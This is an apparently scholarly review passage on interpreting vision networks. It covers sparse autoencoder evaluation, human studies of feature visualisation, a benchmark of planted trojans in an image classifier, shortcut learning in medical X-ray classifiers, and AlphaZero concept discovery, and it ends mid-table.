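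Klotz and colleagues applied their own measures and some older ones to trained autoencoders, an untrained autoencoder with random weights, and purely random activations. The monosemanticity score barely differed among the three. Another older measure, of whether a code preserves similarities between images, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. A good score on either measure is weak evidence that a dictionary has learned anything. This weakness may also help explain the results of Chiaburu and colleagues, who included the monosemanticity score in their comparison.

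Without training, the features matched human labels clearly less well, and their response to edited images fell almost to zero. This is substantial evidence against the claim that autoencoders do no better than chance, because the trained dictionaries did contain features that respond to attributes people had labelled. However, simple classifiers trained directly on the labels matched them much better than the dictionary features did, so the models hold information about these attributes that the dictionaries failed to isolate.

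Larger dictionaries were not always better. A larger set of features matches more labels even if the features are random, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. On the bird photographs, Top-K dictionaries kept matching the labels better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. The extra features seem to have matched things that accompany an attribute rather than the attribute itself.

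Like Network Dissection, this test gives no credit to a coherent feature that has no label. These tests also used transformer versions of CLIP and DINOv2 to encode the images, so we do not yet know how well the results apply to a convolutional classifier.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Autoencoders start training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries. Costa and Tolooshams cite Paulo and Belrose (2026), among others, for the finding that separate runs yield different directions and codes. They also cite theoretical work showing that the data may not determine a single correct dictionary. If two dictionaries reconstruct a layer equally well, reconstruction error can't be used to choose between their features.

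Colin and colleagues measured the problem in their six transformers by training a second autoencoder for each. They counted a feature as stable if some direction in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. The share of stable features ranged from 50% in CLIP to 84% in DINOv2. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, so a threshold of 0.5 is well above chance. But it is also lenient, since it accepts directions almost 60 degrees apart.

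Defenders can point out that when Colin and colleagues recalculated the location scores using only stable features, no model's score moved by more than 3.3 points out of 100, and both supervised models stayed ahead of all four foundation models. Conclusions about a whole model can therefore hold even if its dictionary depends partly on chance.

In CLIP, about half of the features had no counterpart in the second dictionary, which is a problem for someone who wants to explain one decision with one feature. A researcher who found a suspicious direction would need to retrain the autoencoder and check whether it reappears. If it doesn't, it might still be real, because the second run could have divided the same activity differently.

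### Curved features and groups of directions

Dictionaries may also differ because some features, such as orientation, do not lie along a single direction. As a curve turns through a full circle, its angle returns to where it started, and a network can represent this by moving its activations around a loop, which needs at least two dimensions. An autoencoder that assigns one direction to each feature has to cover the loop with many directions, each responding to a small range of angles, and the boundaries between these ranges are largely arbitrary.

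*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by grouping directions into blocks. The autoencoders represent each input with a few blocks and can freely combine the directions within each one. A block's overall strength shows whether the feature is present, and the position within the block shows which version.

The first test used artificial data made by adding together known circles, spheres and other shapes. Blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary Top-K autoencoder. The test favours blocks because the researchers built the data from the kind of feature that blocks are meant to find, but it shows how badly single directions can break up a curved feature when the data contains one.

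InceptionV1's curve detectors provided a test on a real network. One block of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. If $\theta$ is the orientation, the block's contribution to the activations is roughly

$$m(\theta)\approx \bar m+\sum_{\omega=1}^{3}\big(p_\omega\cos\omega\theta+q_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average and each pair $p_\omega,q_\omega$ spans a plane. In the first plane the activations go round once as the curve makes a full turn, in the second they go round twice, and in the third three times. The three planes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. Fel and colleagues conclude that the original units and Gorton's new directions are separate readings of one continuous feature.

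On this account, the network also represents what falls in the gaps between the original units. The account offers another explanation of the double-curve detector, too. The pattern in the second plane is the same for two curves that face opposite ways, so a unit that takes input from that plane would respond to both. If unit 359 takes input from it, the leftover feature that Gorton took for an error could partly reflect a real regularity in the network.

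Enough waves can fit any closed loop, so the formula alone proves little. It is stronger evidence that three waves captured 89% of the variation and that one block covered every angle. A person would describe the feature as a curve with an adjustable orientation, and the block is closer to that description than a long list of separate detectors is.

In DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when the researchers allowed them 16. Blocks also described the activations in fewer bits, mainly because listing the active blocks takes less information than listing the active directions. Picking 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas picking 30 directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. Some blocks tracked properties of a scene rather than parts of an object. One followed the brightness of rendered objects as a virtual sun moved around them.

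Grouping directions into blocks does not make the dictionary unique, because rotating the directions within a block leaves its reconstruction unchanged. Fel and colleagues therefore interpret each block as a whole, then choose axes along the directions in which the activations vary most.

Zhang and colleagues identify a further limit that follows from geometry. In a ReLU autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If other concepts surround a concept, no single feature can isolate it, but several together can, each cutting off a different side. If the concept itself surrounds another, as "dogs other than terriers" might surround "terriers", requiring several features to be active at once cannot isolate it, however large the dictionary. The proof does not cover Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the K most active features, so the region where a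 feature is active can have a more complicated shape.

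## Whether people can read the pictures and find planted faults

Interpreting a single unit or a learned direction usually requires someone to look at a set of pictures and decide what they have in common. Confidence ratings collected by Colin and colleagues showed that people can be sure of a wrong interpretation. Asking people to predict how a unit will respond to a photograph they have not seen is a stricter test, because someone who understands the unit should be able to do it.

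### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly excited one unit and nine that excited it least. These were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the method in *Feature Visualization*. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and had to choose the one that excited the unit more.

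The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. They were more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs.

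The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat. One could object that the photographs had an unfair advantage, since the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is fair for most uses of a classifier, but it doesn't settle which kind of picture better predicts a unit's response to something unusual.

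People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it. Units picked for their clear visualisations, most of them published in the appendix of *Feature Visualization*, were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

Units varied a good deal in difficulty. Borowski and colleagues report that the easy ones seemed to have clear shapes or parts of objects in their reference images, while the hard ones had very varied images or patterns that matched no human concept. This fits the idea that natural parts are easier to read, but it is the researchers' impression rather than a count. They also admit that participants' correct answers often surprised them, for reasons they could not explain.

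### Covering part of a photograph

When two things often appear together in photographs, such as a dog and a tennis ball, synthetic images are supposed to show more clearly which one a unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly excite a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, placing a plain square 90 pixels wide where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to dogs should choose the copy in which the dog is visible.

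Each of five groups had 50 participants, recruited online. The group without reference images scored 60%, presumably because people can guess that covering the main object matters. The group with synthetic images scored 67%. The other three groups, which saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, scored between 66% and 67%.

The two researchers who led the study also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so lack of effort does not explain the low scores. Simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy whose square hides less of the main object gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area.

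Every group that saw pictures did significantly better than the group that saw none, but the improvement was small. The square is a crude tool because it can easily cover both the dog and the ball, and people tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. But these limits applied equally to all the groups, and synthetic images were no better than photographs at the one task where they were supposed to have an advantage.

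### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and newer networks might be easier to read. A larger network has more units, so it may need to mix fewer features in each one, and networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether such networks are easier to read in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. More than 1,900 people did the task of choosing between two photographs, covering 767 units from nine networks. The smallest network was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the others had been trained on 400 million images.

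With photographs as reference images, people scored around 80% for every network. No network was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and people scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were clearly more helpful than those from an ordinary one, which fits the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, but photographs were still much better.

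The score of 80% may overstate how well people understand the units, because the new photographs came from the very top and bottom of each unit's range. For two networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate it more than nearly all others do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people found easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy in these harder tests.

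The harder test would be unfair if a unit responded most strongly to one thing and less strongly to another, because the reference images would then illustrate the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at the top. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because a unit that responded most strongly to cats and slightly less to cars could also produce one smooth hump. Either way, people who had studied a unit's strongest images could say little about its moderate responses, which are far more common in ordinary use.

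The researchers also looked for properties that make a unit easy to read, but found no reliable link with how concentrated its activation is within an image or how rarely it is active. The first result seems to conflict with Colin and colleagues, who found a strong link between small, well-defined areas and interpretability. But they compared the averages of six transformers and used a different task, so both results could be right. Without a property that reliably predicts which units people can read, the only way to find out is to ask them. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

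### A score above chance without the useful images

Participants in the first study may have answered surprisingly well because they could use the images that excite a unit least. Someone who sees ears of corn among those images can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does respond to. Three participants in that study said these images played an important part in their decisions.

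Colin and colleagues measured the effect by repeating the task with examples that reveal very little about a unit. They kept the images that excite the unit least, but replaced those that excite it most with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. People who relied on understanding the unit should have scored 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials). Both results are significantly above chance, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

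The baseline therefore differs between networks, which affects how they rank. ResNet-50 looked easier to read in the earlier comparison, where it scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 above its own (Colin and colleagues give 27), so ViT-B/32 ranks higher by this measure.

Subtraction is not the only possible correction, however. ResNet-50 starts from a higher baseline and has less room to improve. If we divide each gain by the room left above the baseline, we get

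$$\frac{83-60}{100-60}\approx 0.58,\qquad \frac{80-53.6}{100-53.6}\approx 0.57$$

and the two networks are practically level. The control is good evidence that the original ranking is unreliable, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more readable of the two.

It also weakens the comparison of all nine networks. Their scores were close together, and a baseline that varies by six points could create a difference between two networks or hide one. Only two of the nine have a measured baseline. The evidence for the advantage of photographs over synthetic images is stronger, because Borowski and colleagues also ran a version without the weakest images, in which nobody could eliminate an answer that way. People still scored higher with photographs, by 73% to 64% with a single reference image.

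### Different paths to the same label

People may do worse with synthetic images partly because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this without human participants. They used the output units of InceptionV1 because each stands for a known category. If an image optimised for "cat" shows what makes the network classify photographs as cats, it should activate many of the same hidden units as photographs of cats do.

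For each layer, they correlated the activations produced by pairs of images. Two photographs of the same category give the highest similarity one could hope for, and photographs of different categories give the similarity to expect between unrelated images. The position of the optimised image between these limits is

$$r=\frac{s_{\text{optimised}}-s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{different}}}$$

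where $s_{\text{optimised}}$ is its average similarity to photographs of its own category. If two cat photographs had a correlation of 0.5, a cat and an aeroplane 0.3, and a cat and the optimised cat image 0.32, $r$ would be 0.1.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, $r$ was close to zero, meaning that the activations for an optimised cat image resembled those for real cats about as little as the activations for a pizza do. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes the two kinds of image along largely different paths to the same output, and that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

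Some difference is expected, because photographs of a category share backgrounds and lighting as well as the object, while a good optimised image should leave out whatever the unit ignores. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the low-level features may differ, but they argue that the resemblance should appear by the middle layers, where units respond to patterns and parts of objects. The check also covered only output units, which come after all the other layers. An image optimised for a high-low frequency detector passes through only a few layers, and researchers have traced the weights through most of them. The result is therefore most worrying for pictures of units near the output, where there is also the least other evidence.

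Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its feature visualisations misleading while hardly changing how it processes ordinary photographs.

### What the strongest image cannot guarantee

A better optimiser might produce images that follow the natural paths, but a mathematical limit would remain. At best, feature visualisation finds the image that activates a unit most, the image that activates it least, and the activation for each. Geirhos and colleagues asked what these four facts can guarantee about the unit's response to any other image.

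Take two units that each compute a weighted sum of two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

$$f_1=0.9\,x_1+0.1\,x_2,\qquad f_2=0.1\,x_1+0.9\,x_2$$

Both units give their lowest value, 0, when the two pixels are black and their highest value, 1, when both are white, so their visualisations are identical. Nobody could tell from the visualisations which unit they had, even though the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1 when only the first pixel is white.

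The theorem extends this to much more complicated functions. A person who always guesses the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activation can never be wrong by more than half the range. No rule for turning visualisations into predictions can guarantee anything better, because for any visualisation there is a possible network function that fits it exactly and makes the rule wrong by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem shows that no rule can even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

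Knowing that the function is a trained neural network, or that its output never falls when a pixel gets brighter, does not help. A guarantee requires much stronger knowledge. For example, if a unit were a linear function of a single number, its two extreme points would determine the whole line. Knowing that the activation changes only very slowly as the image changes is also enough to answer the easier question.

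The theorem concerns guarantees, so it is compatible with people choosing correctly 82% of the time. A rule can be right on most photographs and still fail badly on some, and the networks that make it fail may be rare in practice. The theorem also does not cover investigations that combine feature visualisation with a unit's weights, drawn test images and photographs from across its activation range, as the work on curve detectors did. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, but not to confirm a conclusion about it.

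### Twelve planted triggers

The experiments that tested people used hidden units, and nobody knew independently what those units respond to. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. In the auditing game, an idea from 2019, one researcher alters a classifier and another tries to diagnose the change from the classifier's internals. The diagnosis can then be checked against the known change.

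Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned a version of this into a benchmark. They retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet so that it acquired 12 trojans, which are planted faults that make a network give a chosen wrong label when a particular trigger appears. The triggers were of three types, with four of each:

| Type of trigger | Example | Wrong label in the example | How often the triggers of this type worked |
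|---|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted on the photograph | A smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 92% to 98% |
| A texture that covers the whole photograph | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 82% to 100% |
| An object that happens to be in the scene | A fork | Cicada | 31% to 43% |

The retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points. A standard test set would show that drop but not its cause, unless it contained the triggers.

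The researchers then used nine tools that generate or select pictures of what leads the network to a given label. For each trojan, each tool made 100 pictures and kept the best ten. People looked at these and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw each tool's pictures, and another group saw the pictures from all nine.

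| Tool | What its pictures show | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A reconstruction of the trigger, with penalties on its size | Among the lowest |
| Feature visualisation, frequency-based method of 2017 | An image optimised for the wrong label | Among the lowest |
| The same method on hidden units | Ten units that most raise the wrong label's score | Among the lowest |
| Feature visualisation drawn by a small network | An image optimised for the wrong label | Among the highest |
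| The same method on hidden units | Ten units that most raise the wrong label's score | In between |
| Adversarial patch | A patch that turns many photographs into the wrong label | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Similar patches made by an image generator | Among the highest |
| SNAFUE | Natural images that affect the network much as those patches do | Among the highest |

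People found the right trigger less than half the time, even with the best tools. Showing them the pictures from all nine tools together gave the best result, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools worked for the texture triggers. The frequency-based method, which was among the least successful, comes from *Feature Visualization*, the source of many of the pictures of InceptionV1's units.

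Pictures of hidden units helped less than pictures of the output unit for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues think the network probably recognises a trigger through many units together, so pictures of single units mostly show irrelevant things. Superposition would also predict this. The benchmark did not test learned directions, which might do better.

The researchers also tried 16 saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision. These methods had an easier task because the image already contained the trigger. Most struggled to locate a pasted patch better than a simple edge detector. The one method that consistently beat the edge detector covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes.

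A follow-up contest invited new methods for the same task. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe four entries, which set a new record on the benchmark. Casper and colleagues still found it challenging to help people diagnose trojans reliably.

### A trigger that nobody can name

The benchmark was easier than a real audit. The tools searched for the cause of one known wrong label, whereas an auditor of an ImageNet classifier would not know which of 1,000 labels to suspect. Participants chose from eight options that included the right answer. Trojans also tend to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label, and Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be much harder to find.

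The most important difference between these triggers and unfamiliar features is that Casper and colleagues deliberately chose triggers the general public would recognise, such as a fork, a strawberry or a jaguar's coat. The survey needed recognisable triggers because it asks people to match a picture to a known thing. Suppose the network instead gave the wrong label whenever some direction in its activation space was strongly active, and the images along that direction had nothing in common that people could describe. A tool might reproduce the trigger perfectly, and people would still have no matching option to choose. Patterns too faint to see raise the same problem, and the researchers left these to other benchmarks because they were evaluating tools for human oversight.

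High scores on the benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that a tool can reveal unfamiliar features. Low scores are more informative, because a tool that cannot help people find a fork is unlikely to help them find something they have never thought of. No tool revealed the texture triggers, which is especially informative because elephant skin and wood grain have ordinary names and convolutional classifiers are known to respond strongly to texture.

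Casper and colleagues also ran SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18 to look for faults that nobody had planted. They found that pasting in a picture of a cat can make the network call an envelope a carton, and that pictures of black and white birds make it more likely to answer "killer whale". They then had language models caption the pictures for each fault and summarise what the pictures had in common. The summaries were accurate for cats and young children but mostly failed for the black and white objects, even though a person can see the resemblance at a glance.

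A trial could avoid names by combining the two kinds of experiment. Researchers would plant a fault that depends on a direction with no agreed description, show people the pictures from each tool, and ask them which new photographs the network will get wrong. The photographs should come from the direction's whole range, so that extreme examples don't inflate the scores. A control group should see uninformative pictures, to account for correct answers reached by elimination.

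## What unfamiliar features mean for a safety audit

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes how Olah thinks studying features could make AI systems safer. Researchers would examine what a model has learned before anyone uses it. If they found that it relied on a dangerous substitute for what they wanted it to learn, they would discard it and train another. Olah wants tools that catch such problems reliably, so that researchers don't have to "get lucky". In a comment on the post, he called it a pretty accurate account of his views.

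An auditor can find a fault with very incomplete knowledge. One well-understood feature is enough to reject a fish classifier that looks for fingers. Declaring a classifier safe because its features look harmless is much harder, and the argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. Researchers can list the network's features.
2. Reviewers can tell what each feature on the list responds to.
3. The list covers whatever drives the network's decisions.
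4. What holds on the audit images also holds in use.

Units that respond to several unrelated things make it hard for an audit to list a network's features. An entry for unit 55 of InceptionV1 would cover cats, foxes and cars, so it would not describe a single feature. Learned directions in activation space may separate the three, but these directions can change from one training run to the next, so a list of them would depend partly on chance.

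Coherent but unfamiliar features are hard for reviewers to identify. High-low frequency detectors confused even the researchers who later explained them. A reviewer with a few minutes for each unit would probably have labeled them object-boundary detectors or given up.

An audit's list of features may be incomplete because a network can use patterns too faint for people to see. In Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, networks learned to recognise deer from such patterns alone. A reviewer who works from regularised pictures could list every visible feature of such a network and still miss the patterns it uses.

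Texture detectors cause trouble when the images change. A fur detector can pass for a dog detector until someone photographs a sheepskin rug.

Small doubts about each premise also compound. Suppose a fault depends on one feature, and there is an 80% chance that the feature is on the list, an 80% chance that reviewers then understand it, and an 80% chance that they then foresee the harm it will do in use. The audit will catch the fault with a probability of $0.8^3\approx0.51$.

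An auditor also needs a way to check that the list is complete. In the same discussion, Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, proposed that an explanation is faithful if researchers can build an interpretable network from it and substitute that network for the original without affecting final accuracy. This is a demanding test, but overall accuracy is too coarse for a safety audit. It can hide a near-total failure on one category, as it did when the ski-resort units were removed. A replacement network could lack a dangerous feature and still pass if that feature rarely matters on the test images.

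### Recorded race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard convolutional networks to predict the race that patients had reported. They define race as a social category, not a biological one. Their three main datasets contain chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients.

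The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient from a given group higher than one chosen at random from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, tested on the same dataset | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, tested on a different dataset | 0.91 to 0.98 |
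| Chest CT scans, tested on a different dataset | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

Known differences between the patient groups therefore explain little of the result. Disease may play some part, because the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases. But balancing a dataset usually makes it smaller, which could also lower the AUC.

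Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the cue by training networks on X-rays from which they had filtered out either the high or the low spatial frequencies. Without the high frequencies, performance dropped sharply only once the image was badly degraded. Without the low frequencies, networks still performed well on images in which the radiologists on the team could not recognise any anatomy, or even tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

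Lowering the resolution to 160×160 pixels made little difference, with the AUC still above 0.95, and even 4×4 images gave results better than chance. Noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur to between 0.64 and 0.72.

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the features their models used to predict race from X-rays by location, by frequency or by any known difference between the groups. Clipping the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, left the AUC at about 0.95. When they divided the images into a 3×3 grid, removing any one square had little effect, and a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Covering the areas that saliency maps marked as important reduced performance more, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above.

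The grid experiment points to a general problem for audits. If each of nine squares carries enough information for the prediction, removing any one of them won't change it, so every square will seem unimportant in a test that removes one at a time. Similarly, an auditor could switch off each of nine redundant hidden features in turn, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the network didn't use any of them.

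These networks learned to predict race because the researchers trained them to. The experiments show that the information is in the images and that a network can extract it, but not that a network trained to diagnose pneumonia extracts it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new difference in performance between racial groups. But they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability". They infer this from their results and earlier studies that found such differences. This is a reasonable suspicion, but they did not test it.

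### Shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built classifiers in the same way to find out what such classifiers relied on. Their main classifier was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network.

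In the usual training data, the 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single hospital in the United States, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not, would therefore predict the label, which made the task suspiciously easy.

The classifier did well on new images from the same collections. When the researchers tested it on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, it lost half its predictive performance. A classifier trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original collections also did much worse, even though all the Spanish images came from one region. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did the original network when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

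A drop in accuracy shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. DeGrave and colleagues looked for it in three steps. They began with saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. But the maps also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and laterality markers (small symbols that distinguish the patient's left side from the right).

The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the reverse. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which matches what radiologists look for. It also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, so the alterations included most of what the classifiers used.

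Finally, the researchers tested the suspected features directly. When they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction they expected. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two collections tended to be positioned differently.

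This is close to a model audit, and it worked partly because the cues were easy to recognise. A laterality marker sits in one place, and anyone who works with X-rays knows what it is. Gichoya and colleagues also used saliency maps and covered parts of the image, but they could not identify the cue their network used, which was spread across the whole X-ray and had no name. Whether these tools succeed can therefore depend on the kind of feature the network relies on.

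Testing at a new hospital is not a complete safeguard either. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If one sex or one of these views is more common among COVID-19 patients everywhere, a classifier can rely on that pattern and still pass an external test.

Later tools check the training data before anyone builds a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative cases with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in the widely available COVIDx dataset, but neither shortcut in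 three datasets curated by medical professionals.

One of those three was BIMCV, from which DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish COVID-19 cases. They paired these with negative images from another collection, so the findings don't conflict, but the comparison shows that a clean result is little evidence against shortcuts outside the list. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a broader tool, AutoQC, which summarises large collections of X-rays and picks out images for people to check by hand. It helps developers catch problems such as text annotations and unusual patient positions. Like the detectives, it examines the data, so it can't show which of the available shortcuts a trained classifier has learned.

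### Olah's conjecture and Filan's objections

Hubinger reports a conjecture from Olah that as models improve, their features will become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and learn muddled versions instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer, and Olah's example is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than the older AlexNet. He expects this to continue until models reach roughly human performance. After that, the concepts would still be well defined but would become increasingly alien.

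Features that represent unfamiliar concepts would pose a different problem for an auditor than units that mix several concepts. Better tools can separate a mixed unit into its parts, but when a feature is already separate and still unfamiliar, a person has to learn the concept it represents.

Olah thought people could learn to understand unfamiliar features, at least for a while. Asked about the Go-playing program AlphaGo, he stressed that he was speculating but said it must have abstractions that human players lack. He said even ordinary vision models have abstractions that people lack until they spend a lot of time studying the models, and that he had learned more about telling dog breeds apart than he needed to know. He hoped that new abstractions would be useful to anyone who learned them, but would take more and more effort to understand.

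Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, was not convinced when he later reviewed the post. He accepted that better classifiers seem to have more human-like concepts, but considered this weak evidence because nobody knew in detail how the networks construct them. He also noted that images optimised to excite a unit look bizarre if the search is wide enough, which suggests that people do not really understand what the unit represents.

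Filan also distinguished between a network having a concept and researchers being able to recover it. Humans have concepts that other humans understand easily, yet neuroscientists can't read most of them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A network could likewise use familiar concepts that nobody manages to find in its weights. By the time of his review, Olah's team had published its work on circuits, which explained some internals. But the team had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that approach to scale.

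The work on curve detectors answers the first objection for one family of features, but it took months, so the objection about scale still stands.

The evidence that features become clearer as models improve is also thin. None of the nine networks that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and Colin and colleagues found no significant link between interpretability and performance on any of three tasks. These results contradict the simple version of the conjecture, that more capable models are always easier to understand, but for several reasons they don't settle the question.

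Olah predicted that interpretability would rise and then fall as models became more capable. If it went 1, 3, 5, 3, 1 as capability increased in equal steps, the correlation between them would be exactly zero, even though capability completely determined interpretability. To see this pattern, Colin and colleagues would need models from well before and well after the peak. They tested six fairly strong vision transformers, five of them about the same size, and no convolutional networks.

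The results are also compatible with a substantial decline. Performance on image segmentation had a correlation of −0.77 with the plausibility of people's descriptions, narrowly missing statistical significance ($p=0.07$). For a task that required grouping the parts of an object, the correlation was 0.09.

Even a confirmed decline would not show that the features had become alien in Olah's sense. A feature that responds over a large area, as many did in the less interpretable models, might be a precise concept that covers a whole scene or just a muddle, and we can't tell which from the scores. The study suggests that an auditor can't assume a more accurate model will be easier to inspect.

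### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Filan had suggested a practical test. Go players had learned a great deal from watching strong programs play, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about the game by looking inside one. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess knowledge inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level without human games. Its convolutional network represents a position as an 8×8 grid with 256 channels in the layer they mainly used, so the activation space is similar to that of an image classifier.

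AlphaZero also searches ahead through possible moves. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line it had considered. They assumed that some concept explained the choice and looked for a direction that measured it. If $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the chosen and the worse line, they solved

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

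The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high on the concept at every step. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, keeps the direction to as few units as possible. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. To focus on advanced ideas, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different best moves.

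This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered twice. They first checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. The researchers compared it with students trained on random positions to see how much of the improvement was specific to the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

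The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the activations for 17,184 positions in human games, then from the same number in AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

In the human study, four leading grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or verbal explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

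| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
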